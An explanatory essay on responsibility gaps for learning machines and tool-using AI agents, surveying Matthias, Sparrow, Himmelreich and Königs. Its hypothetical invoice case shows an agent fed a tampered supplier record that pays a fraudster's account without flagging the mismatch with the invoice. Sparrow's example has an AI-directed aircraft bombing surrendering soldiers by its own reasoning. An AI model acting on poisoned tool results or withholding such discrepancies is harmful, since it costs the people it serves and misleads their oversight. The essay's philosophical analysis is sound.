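# Responsibility gaps for learning systems and AI agents that act through tools

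## Responsibility, learned behaviour and how an AI agent uses tools

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems answerable, though no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that learn how to behave, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since argued about whether such gaps exist and what to do about them. Much of the debate has concerned weapons and self-driving cars, but it now extends to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) in a software loop that chooses actions, carries them out and reacts to the results. It acts through tools, which are functions or services outside the model, such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Often one company trains the model, another writes the loop and others run the tools.

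### What "responsible" can mean

Most discussions go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of meanings of "responsibility", which *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts to machine learning. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), illustrates several of them with one example. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible because her stumble was one of the causes of the deaths, but that alone doesn't make her blameworthy. If she had wanted her colleagues dead and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be culpable, meaning that she would deserve blame for the harm because of what she did and knew. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such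 as checking the tubes for cracks, and she has those duties even when nothing breaks.

Answerability means owing others an explanation of what happened and why. The scientist who stumbled chose to carry the tube by hand, and her colleagues' families can fairly ask her why. A good enough reason may clear her. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it does not always require fault. Under vicarious liability, her employer might have to pay for her carelessness even if it did nothing wrong itself. American courts also apply strict liability to some defective products, regardless of how careful the manufacturer was, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A court can therefore order someone to pay without deciding who was to blame.

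Philosophers usually require control and knowledge for culpability, in addition to a causal part in the harm. A person has control if they could in practice have chosen not to bring the harm about and nobody was forcing them. They have knowledge if they could reasonably have foreseen what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to act as a separate condition, while Porter and colleagues include it in control. Porter and colleagues require control and knowledge for answerability as well. On their account, blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect.

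Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. A driver who runs a red light and causes an accident is culpable even if she had never heard of the rule, because drivers ought to know it. What people ought to know also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, when worms were still new. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that as an excuse today, but it is less obvious that he was negligent at the time.

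Foresight can also be more or less exact. Someone can know that accidents of a certain kind happen without knowing that one is about to happen now. Similarly, a person can control whether to start a machine but not what it does once it is running. Much of the dispute over learning machines is about which kind of foresight and which kind of control culpability requires.

Few people currently think the machine itself could be to blame. Porter and colleagues rule it out because an AI system cannot choose to act differently. The handbook chapter rules it out for current systems because blame and punishment cannot affect them. Companies, however, can have legal duties and pay damages, and Porter and colleagues treat them as morally responsible too, in a sense that reduces to the choices of the people inside them.

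### No one, someone unknown, or too many people

It is easy to mistake other problems for a responsibility gap. You step in chewing gum on a sunny afternoon and look round for the culprit, who is long gone. Somebody dropped the gum and deserves a telling-off, and all you lack is the name. The handbook chapter uses this case to separate a problem of knowledge from a problem about what exists. In a true gap, no amount of investigation would turn up a culpable person, because there isn't one. (Later writers split the gap itself into four kinds, according to the sort of responsibility that goes missing.)

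The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm and their shares are hard to tell apart. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was already unstable. The chapter concludes that several people were morally responsible, but that it was hard to work out how much responsibility each bore. The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and an inadequate response to accident reports all played a part.

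The problem of many hands is harder to separate from a true gap than the ferry case suggests. If every contributor did something small and reasonable, and only the combination caused harm, there may be nobody who is culpable. The distinction still matters in practice because better records help to find an unknown culprit or to divide responsibility among contributors. They cannot close a true gap, though they might show that one exists.

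The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which the last human in the chain absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. They consider her negligent, but not solely responsible. An earlier version of their work, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), also objects to a UNESCO recommendation that liability should "always" be traced to people according to their roles. They argue that holding a role is not enough, because a system can cause harm without any role-holder having done something wrong.

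### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A programmer who wants to block payments over £10,000 can write a line of code that blocks them. Anyone can read that line, and if it is wrong, someone made a mistake in writing it. In machine learning, the developer instead sets up a model with a very large number of adjustable values and feeds it examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values to bring the outputs closer to the ones the developer wants. Learned behaviour is what a system does because of training or experience, without a programmer having written a rule for it. Porter and colleagues describe such systems as reaching goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which leaves more uncertainty about their outputs than ordinary software does.

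Learned behaviour still reflects the developer's choices, because the developer picks the examples and decides which outputs to reward. AI agents learn to use tools partly in this way. According to *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Claude calls tools in certain formats more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because it was trained on thousands of successful runs with those formats.

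Some machines keep learning after they are sold. Sony's robot dog AIBO, from 1999, adapted its walk to its owner's house. The language model inside an agent usually stays fixed while the agent works, but its behaviour varies with the text it receives, and Gabison and Xian note that it can vary between trials even with the same prompt. Written instructions to the model are rules that a person wrote in ordinary language. The model usually follows them, but it does not execute them the way a computer executes code.

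### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent needs a supplier's bank details. The software around the model sends it the conversation so far and a definition of each available tool. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally states the inputs the tool accepts. The model reads all this and produces a structured request containing the name of the lookup tool and the supplier's name as the input.

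At this point nothing has happened in the outside world. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own". The surrounding software checks the request and runs it, then adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. The model may then propose another call, perhaps a payment. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

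How thorough the check is depends on whoever wrote the software. The standard recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the design of that step open. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes ready-made code that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop. People can set an agent's interface and permissions in advance. The interface defines which calls the agent can make, what form they take and what they return. A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, on which calls the agent may make, within what limits and with whose approval.

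This arrangement divides information among the model, the tool servers and the host, which is the application that runs the agent. The model receives a tool's definition and the result of each call, but not the code or data behind them. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation and passes each tool server only what it needs. If a large payment depends on looking up a supplier's account number, the lookup service receives the supplier's name but no sign of the payment, and the model receives the number but no record of how it got into the database. The host handles both messages, but it has no access to the internal workings of a service that another company runs.

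### Who decides what

The model developer trains the model, deciding what behaviour to reward and what to tell customers about the model's failings. The agent builder writes the software around the model, connects the tools, drafts the standing instructions and decides what the software checks before it runs a tool call. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. It chooses the agent's tasks, the accounts the agent can reach and the actions that need a person's approval. A tool provider supplies and runs a tool, so it controls what the tool does and who can change the data behind it. A plugin is a third-party tool that connects through a standard interface. The user gives the agent its task and, if the deployer has arranged it, approves or stops particular actions.

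Other authors divide the chain slightly differently. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its guidance *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds platform providers and calls agent builders system providers or app developers. Gabison and Xian distinguish model providers, agent providers and a "principal", the person or company that delegates the task. One organisation can also hold several roles. A firm that writes its own agent is both builder and deployer, and Anthropic is both model developer and tool provider when it runs web searches for Claude on its own servers.

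### The invoice case

In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent's tools are a mail reader, a supplier lookup that another company runs, and a payment service. It has instructions to confirm bank details with the lookup before paying, because forged invoices sometimes arrive by email. The firm requires a person to approve any payment above £50,000.

A regular supplier sends a genuine invoice for £40,000 with its correct account number. Two days earlier, a fraudster had used a stolen password to change the supplier's record in the lookup, which now returns the fraudster's account number in an ordinary format. The model has two different account numbers, and nobody has written a rule for what to do when they differ. It requests a payment to the account from the lookup and doesn't mention the mismatch. The software checks the format and the amount, finds both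 in order and runs the call. Three weeks later, the supplier reports that it hasn't been paid.

| Party | What it did | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to call tools and act on their results | That its models sometimes act on false results; nothing about this firm or this lookup |
| Agent builder | Made the mail reader, connected the other two tools, wrote the instructions and the checks on format and amount | That fraudsters change bank details; it had thought about forged invoices and not about a false lookup |
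| Deployer (the firm) | Chose the agent and the lookup, and set the £50,000 limit | That most payments would go out without a person looking at them, and that money is hard to get back |
| Lookup provider | Let suppliers edit their own records with a password, and returned the altered record | That criminals go after such records; it found out about this change only afterwards |
| Payment service | Carried out a properly authorised instruction | That the account existed and the firm had the funds; nothing about the invoice |
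| User (an accounts clerk) | Told the agent to pay the month's invoices, and read a summary the next morning | That the firm owed the money; the summary left out account numbers |

The agent's log records every call and every result, so the sequence of events is not in dispute. The fraudster's guilt is not in dispute either, though the police may never find out who it was, which makes that part of the case a chewing-gum problem. It is still an open question whether anyone else is culpable for the £40,000 leaving the firm's account. All the companies in the table except the payment service knew something about this kind of harm, but none of the parties foresaw this instance. The agent sent the money to the wrong place because it had learned to pay using the lookup's number even when the invoice showed a different one.

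## The case that learning machines leave no one responsible

None of the parties in the invoice case foresaw that particular payment. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn how to behave, this kind of ignorance is unavoidable, and that it removes the grounds for holding anyone responsible. Matthias, a former programmer, drew his examples from engineering. Much of the later debate starts from his paper, though the philosopher John Danaher has called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023).

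### Control and the operating manual

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the usual control and knowledge conditions for responsibility, but treats knowing the relevant facts as part of control.

With machines, the operating manual shows who has that control. It describes what the machine does in normal use, so the operator can predict what it will do and decide how to use it. The operator is therefore responsible for any harm the machine causes while working as described, but if it does something else, it is faulty and the manufacturer is responsible. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows what a candle does, for example, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

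Matthias doesn't set out his argument in steps, but it comes to this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for whatever the specification covers, and the maker answers for departures from it.
3. Some machines change their own rules while in use, in response to what they encounter there.
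4. Nobody can write such a specification for these machines, because their behaviour depends on events that happen after they leave the maker.
5. The operator therefore cannot predict what such a machine will do, and the maker can neither predict nor prevent it.
6. So neither of them has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

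The argument depends largely on how exact a specification has to be. Matthias has in mind a precise set of actions and reactions. But a maker could write a looser specification even for a learning machine, such as that it will nearly always do well and will occasionally do something odd.

### The Mars vehicle and the elevator

In the first version of Matthias's Mars story, a NASA technician steers a vehicle from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible. Society treats the loss like other accidents and shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

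In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When a later image is similar, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, since similar ground usually looks similar, and that the code contained no mistake. The vehicle chose its route partly from records it had made on Mars, which were not part of the program.

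Nobody is responsible in either version, so it isn't obvious why the second is a new problem. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, offers a way to tell them apart. A gap exists when strong intuitions call for more responsibility than the leading theories allow us to assign to anyone. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to answer for it. Matthias needs the self-steering vehicle to feel different from the storm, and for a lost vehicle with no victims that is doubtful. (*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the whole concept defective and proposes two narrower ones in its place, one about knowledge and one about control.)

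The elevator case does have a victim. Large office buildings already used elevators that adapted to traffic, typically with neural networks and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Matthias imagines a tower with 90 floors and 16 elevators. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should learn to leave idle elevators waiting there, and it should stop when the conference ends. It can only learn this by trying different actions, some of which will be wrong.

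One day the elevator system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer replies that the elevator had altered its own settings to suit the building, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the wait. Even a mathematical proof that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time wouldn't rule out mistakes along the way. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for what the elevator did that day.

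The elevator case is more persuasive than the Mars case, but it leaves out some of the manufacturer's choices. Somebody decided that the system should minimise overall waiting time, which can still leave one person waiting very long. Even with a system that learns, the manufacturer could have added a fixed rule to send an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes.

His other two cases are a program that diagnoses lung cancer and a robot dog. The designers of the cancer program made it very unlikely to miss a tumour, accepting more false alarms in return, and intended it for places without an experienced pathologist. This case fits the argument badly, because everyone knows about the false alarms in advance and they don't depend on the program learning in use. The dog, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, is a much better example. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops round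 the apartment and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

### How the programmer loses control

Matthias supports premises 3 to 5 with a short history of programming techniques. It starts with conventional programs, in which the programmer writes every statement and any error is her own.

Programmers first lose some control with symbolic systems, which store facts and rules in a readable form and draw conclusions from them. One of Matthias's examples is a set of rules for finding faults in a motor. The programmer writes the rules but no longer decides the order in which the system applies them, and may not know that order. Matthias doesn't think this matters much, because people can still read the rules and correct them.

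With neural networks, according to Matthias, the designer loses the ability to look up what the system has learned and, more importantly, to see what it has failed to learn. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections and contains no list of it. The designer can still feed it test cases and watch the outputs.

A designer can learn something by testing a network that has stopped changing. With reinforcement learning, as in the elevator example, the system keeps learning while in use, so a test result may be out of date by the following week. The designer also has to permit errors, which would be defects to remove in a conventional program, because the system cannot improve without them.

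Genetic programming adds another step between the designer and the product. A computer generates many candidate programs, then repeatedly discards the ones that do badly and recombines and varies the rest, so no person writes the final program.

Finally, autonomous agents act where their maker cannot see them. Matthias's examples are software that indexes the web, space vehicles and missile targeting systems. If something goes wrong, the maker may not learn of it until it is too late to step in. The operator often cannot oversee the machine either. Some machines have information that the operator lacks, and others, such as those that control nuclear power plants, handle too many variables too fast for a person to follow.

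He concedes that the designer of a neural network still fixes its architecture, its inputs and outputs, and what those inputs and outputs mean. The designer of a simple genetic algorithm, which evolves a solution and not a program, still chooses the symbols that make up a solution and what each one stands for. Only genetic programming takes away what he calls "even this minimal amount of control".

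"Minimal" seems too weak a word for the designer's control. If an elevator controller can output only floor numbers, it can strand an executive, but it cannot open the doors between floors. Whoever defined those outputs has real control over which kinds of harm the controller can cause, but almost none over when it causes them. Matthias's conclusion follows only if responsibility depends on control over the particular instance of harm.

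The history also runs several losses together. Being unable to read a program is different from being unable to predict it, and both are different from being too far away to intervene. A conventional program on Mars is out of reach as well. Matthias could fairly answer that a single machine can suffer from all of these problems at once. But he also says that control passes from the maker to the environment by degrees, and he never says how much is enough. Responsibility might shrink by degrees too, without disappearing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates his argument for AI agents on the ground that nobody has complete control over them, which is a weaker claim than the one he needs. (Whether his premises fit agents whose models stay fixed while they work is a question for a later section.)

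### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Matthias's examples are all mishaps, but Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers a deliberate killing. An aircraft directed by an AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system has made no targeting error, its orders were clear, and it has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

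Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks armies owe their enemies at least that much respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Without someone to prosecute, the rules of war would also lose much of their force. He then considers who could be responsible in this case.

The programmer is to blame if the design was negligent, but it may not have been. If the makers told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. Sparrow puts more weight on another argument, that a system which learns from experience and makes its own decisions can choose something its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

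That points to the commanding officer, and for existing weapons Sparrow accepts this answer. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. But artillery doesn't select its targets. If a weapon really does, the officer's orders influence what it attacks but don't determine it. Sparrow believes that once weapons become autonomous enough, it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible.

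Sparrow thinks a machine could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. An army could switch the machine off or destroy it, but that would not be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously, so that they would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would count morally as a person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to spare people from war.

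Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make enough decisions of their own that their commanders do not control them, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to remain, for the foreseeable future, too independent for officers to control but unable to bear full responsibility themselves. He argues that using them is therefore unfair either to the people they kill, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame. He concludes that armies should not use them.

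Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts that this solution would last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the enemy can jam the link to the operator. The person may also be relying on a machine's judgement, as a pilot does when she fires because the computer has marked an aircraft as hostile.

Sparrow's argument resembles Matthias's but depends on a stronger idea of autonomy. Sparrow says that unpredictability is not enough to create a responsibility gap. If a weapon is merely hard to predict, it may be comparable to artillery, and the commander is responsible for what it does. The gap arises only when the weapon acts for reasons and in some sense chooses its own ends, and he admits that what it means for a machine to be able to choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and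 Robots' Killings*, place automated elevators below this level of autonomy. By Sparrow's test, Matthias's elevator may therefore be comparable to artillery, and whoever put it into service would be responsible for what it does.

In a note, Sparrow also calls his claim about autonomy an oversimplification, because other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for example by creating the circumstances in which it acts. An officer who launches the aircraft surely helps create those circumstances.

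### Weak points in Matthias's argument

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that the maker of a learning machine can be neither morally responsible nor liable. The conclusion about liability doesn't follow, because the law already makes employers and some manufacturers pay for harms that were not their fault. A legislature could likewise make elevator companies pay stranded executives, whether or not anyone had control of the elevator.

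Matthias's best reply is to give up his claim about liability and keep the one about culpability. As Da Silva points out, making someone pay can deal with some of the practical problems but leave the moral gap open, because the person who pays may not be the person who deserves blame, if there is one. Matthias later moved in this direction. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he still maintains that humans cannot justly be responsible for what certain machines do, but he proposes five separate criteria for purely legal responsibility. The reply works, but it undercuts his warning that learning machines threaten the foundations of liability law.

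A footnote to the elevator case is a bigger problem for his argument. In it, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Sparrow grants that a proper warning passes responsibility to whoever uses the system anyway. Together, these concessions seem to let warnings divide responsibility between maker and operator, as specifications did before. The maker is responsible for the harm if it gave no proper warning, and otherwise the operator who ignored the warning is responsible, which seems to leave no gap.

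Matthias calls the footnote "a different point", and this reply has some merit. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she can plan around it. A warning that the elevator may sometimes leave a passenger waiting doesn't tell her when this will happen, to whom, or how to prevent it. Failing to warn is also a separate wrong, which the manufacturer would have committed even if the elevator had never stranded anyone. Matthias adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But his reply holds only if blame requires control over the particular event. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the conclusion that Matthias and Sparrow share, and many of their critics say that knowingly taking a risk is enough for blame.

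A maker might be able to show that its machine is very reliable, for example that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best possible performance. Matthias says in another footnote that such a statistic does not rule out errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. This dismisses statistics too quickly, because we often use them to judge whether engineers have done their job. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. Their example is a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. We can't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the company has fallen short, but we can from the figures for all patients.

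In defence of Matthias, a product can be reliable enough that nobody is to blame for the harm it still does. If a drug meets its standard but causes a patient to hallucinate, Simpson and Müller say, nobody is to blame, although the company may owe compensation. They reject Sparrow's gap but accept this one, which they call a blameworthiness gap, and extend it to military robots. If robots exposed civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and to as little as the technology allowed, there might be nobody to blame for the civilians the robots still killed by mistake.

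Matthias is right that nobody is culpable for some harms, but not for the reason he gave. Simpson and Müller find the same gap when a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, and bridges do not learn. If the mistake made by Matthias's learning elevator is excusable on the same grounds as the bridge's collapse, learning has not created a new kind of gap, though it may make the old kind more common or make it harder to say how reliable a machine ought to be. This seems to be the most damaging weak point in his argument. He cannot answer it just by pointing out that nobody could predict the failure, because nobody predicted the flood either. He would have to show that a failure caused by learning differs morally from one caused by bad luck.

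He also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines. Planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs, he says, and most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He offers no evidence about what citizens would accept. His claim that we cannot avoid responsibility gaps depends on this assumption, although the existence of the gaps does not. An elevator company could stop its system from learning after a trial period and accept somewhat longer waits, and Sparrow's answer for weapons is not to use them.

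The cancer program supports Matthias's argument here better than the elevator does. Where there is no pathologist, refusing to use the program leaves patients undiagnosed, and requiring an expert to check every result would defeat its purpose. But Matthias also says that in this case society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If he is right, someone chose to take the risk, even if it is hard to say who.

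Danaher thinks some gaps are worth having. When every option is terrible, as when doctors had to ration ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic, handing the choice to a machine might spare people a moral burden. Matthias told The Irish Times that this would be worse than rolling dice, because dice are at least random, while an AI system carries hidden values from the society that built it. He also said there was still no accepted solution to the responsibility gap and that it was widening into an "abyss". But he is even more convinced than when he first wrote about the gap that AI is not the main problem. He said societies had already "sleepwalked" into a much larger gap, in which powerful companies escape responsibility for what they do, and he thinks AI can only make that worse.

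## The case that the people who deploy them remain responsible

Matthias and Sparrow both assume that a person can be responsible for harm a machine causes only if they have control over what it is doing at the time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects that assumption and concludes that it is usually fair to hold the person who decided to use the machine responsible. Several philosophers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments, and some add that a responsibility gap wouldn't matter much even if it existed.

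### The driver with epilepsy

A driver has an epileptic seizure, loses control of her car and seriously injures a cyclist. She could do nothing once the seizure began, but the handbook chapter argues that most people would still hold her responsible because of what she knew before she set off. She knew that she might have a seizure and that it could cause an accident, although she had no idea that one was coming in the next few minutes. She could weigh that risk against her wish to drive before she got into the car.

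The chapter treats three conditions as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility: the person helped to cause the harm, she made a decision that she was able to think over, and she knew enough about what might follow. The decision also has to be what led to the harm, so someone who decides to kill the king is not responsible for his death if another assassin gets there first. The conditions don't include control over later events. The driver's case shows that people can be responsible for things they can't control, though often they aren't, as with the weather.

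The chapter acknowledges the opposite intuition. A soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a working pistol is responsible for the death. Suppose he instead approves a strike by a drone that has searched for the suspect by itself, and a manufacturing fault has led it to the wrong person. He is still responsible, but most people would say less so. It does not follow that a soldier who left every decision to the machine would not be responsible at all, because the driver in the epilepsy case was responsible despite having no control at the moment of the crash.

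A second example concerns an officer who gives a child a gun and sends him to fight. The child kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but nearly everyone would blame the officer, who knew this could happen and that he couldn't stop it once the child was in the field. The chapter argues that there is no reason to treat an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon differently. Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. The chapter's view of the officer seems right, but the example is less useful for ordinary machines. Arming a child is a serious wrong whatever the child does next, and we may be blaming the officer for that, whereas using a self-driving car or a payment agent is not wrong in itself.

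The epilepsy case has a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose the driver's medication had prevented seizures for years and her doctor had cleared her to drive. If she drove knowing that a small risk remained, and a seizure then led her to injure someone, she would still meet all three conditions. Many people would call that an accident and feel sorry for her. Every driver knows that drivers sometimes hit cyclists, so the three conditions would make even the most careful driver responsible for any collision. It would be hard to defend the argument by calling these drivers responsible but blameless, because the chapter defines a responsible person as someone whom it would be right to punish or criticise. The argument needs a further condition, that the person should not have taken the risk. With that condition, it still makes careless users of learning machines responsible, but not careful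 ones.

### How exact foresight has to be

The chapter applies its conditions to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills a civilian and to the occupant of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist. Designers and producers may also be responsible, but one responsible person is enough to refute the claim that nobody is. The accidents such machines cause are of a few familiar kinds, though neither the commander nor the occupant can predict when or where one will happen, because the machine learned its behaviour. Weapons kill civilians and destroy their homes, and cars run into people. A commander who doesn't know this ought to, since anyone who uses a machine has a duty to consider what could go wrong. He can also weigh the danger to civilians against the lives of his own troops, just as the occupant can weigh the danger to cyclists against being able to work on the way.

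On this view, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame, because that is all a person needs to know to decide whether to take the risk. The driver didn't have to know when her next seizure would come. If blame required foreseeing the particular accident, we couldn't blame people for most ordinary carelessness either. A builder who leaves a hole uncovered doesn't know who will fall into it or when.

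It is less clear how broadly we may describe a kind of harm. The firm in the invoice case knew that payments sometimes go to fraudsters, so it foresaw the harm under that description, but it did not foresee a conflict between the invoice and the lookup. Any harm is foreseeable if we describe it broadly enough, since everyone knows that machines go wrong, and no harm is foreseeable if we describe it very narrowly. A reasonable test might be whether someone could have worked out from the description which precaution to take. "Payments may go to fraudsters" suggests checking the account details, which the firm's agent had instructions to do. "The lookup may be wrong" would have suggested comparing its answer with the invoice. Nobody had thought of this, but it would not have taken much imagination, so ignorance is a weak excuse for the firm and the agent builder.

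The chapter allows that responsibility gaps may occur when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This possibility matters more for general-purpose systems than for weapons and cars, because it is harder to list the kinds of harm that a general-purpose system can do.

Anyone who believes in a gap for foreseeable harms has to show either that we are wrong to blame people like the driver or that learning machines differ from her seizure in a morally relevant way. Sparrow could reply that an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, whereas a seizure involves no choice, and return to his comparison with parents whose children have left home. But we excuse parents partly because their adult children can be blamed themselves. Sparrow doesn't think a weapon can be blamed, so its choices give its commander a much weaker excuse.

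### Control over the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that a commander can meet this requirement. In his main example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone misidentifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them.

Himmelreich uses a strict definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about, and it would not occur without that order. Both conditions must hold in the actual situation and in all relevantly similar ones. If she orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound, she controls whether the bombing happens, even though the drone carries it out. If she orders it to patrol and find its own targets, she doesn't control whether it bombs any particular one, because in slightly different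 circumstances it would have picked another target or none. But she does control a broader outcome, in which the drone goes out and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. Without her order, there would be no risk of a wrongful bombing.

He compares this with a killer who holds two victims and uses a machine to kill one of them at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer, unlike the commander, has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case without them. A mountain rescue commander sends her rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and one of the rangers die. She wanted everyone to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps to apologise.

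Himmelreich therefore holds the drone's commander responsible for taking a risk, but not for the bombing itself. He accepts this slightly odd result because he thinks responsibility requires control and she had no control over that particular bombing. He notes that other philosophers would give up the control requirement and hold her responsible for the bombing. Some believe in moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as the handbook chapter does with the driver.

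Himmelreich also considers a machine that kills illegitimate targets on purpose, as the aircraft in Sparrow's example does. He thinks the commander has the same control whether the machine acts on a false belief or a bad intention, because she took the risk of both. He also thinks she can't easily plead ignorance, because no soldier or machine is perfect at telling targets apart, and he expects armed forces to test such weapons and tell commanders how often they fail.

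A sceptic might object that the broader outcome is almost empty. Saying that the drone goes out and bombs something or nothing adds little to saying that it goes out, and Matthias never denied that operators control whether to switch a machine on. This objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the cases of the killer and the rescue commander, which make it plausible that people must answer for a risk if they decided whether anyone would face it. Himmelreich doesn't claim much more than that. He leaves open when the commander is also blameworthy, how unlikely a result can be and still count as part of the risk she took, and what changes when a whole organisation makes the decision. His argument also applies only where she could have avoided the risk by not deploying the weapon.

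In the invoice case, the firm decided that payments of up to £50,000 would go out without anyone looking at them. If Himmelreich is right, it owes the supplier an explanation of that decision, though not necessarily an admission of fault. The builder and the lookup provider may owe explanations of their own. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. (A related proposal, in *Uncovering the gap* (2025), is that responsibility gaps reduce to the problem of many hands or to questions about collective agency.)

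### Careless and careful people

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who deploys a vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to find out what could go wrong. It injures bystanders. She is obviously to blame, and would be more so if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted people to get hurt. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice, and that a gap can plausibly arise only when everyone involved was careful and meant well.

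This creates a dilemma for people who believe in responsibility gaps. They must either insist that autonomy excuses even the negligent engineer, which is very hard to believe, or describe behaviour that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. Königs thinks nobody has yet described such behaviour, although he doesn't rule out that someone could.

The invoice case might come close to what he is asking for. An accounts clerk who had both account numbers in front of her and paid the wrong one without a word would have been careless. The agent did the same thing, but it makes no sense to blame the agent. If the firm and the builder had taken every precaution that others could reasonably expect, nobody would have been careless, even though the payment looks like a careless act. The case also fits Himmelreich's definition of a gap, in which a machine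 does something that no one is responsible for but that a human would have been responsible for if she had done it. Königs objects that a human might or might not have been responsible, depending on details the definition leaves out, but for the clerk, at least, those details are easy to supply.

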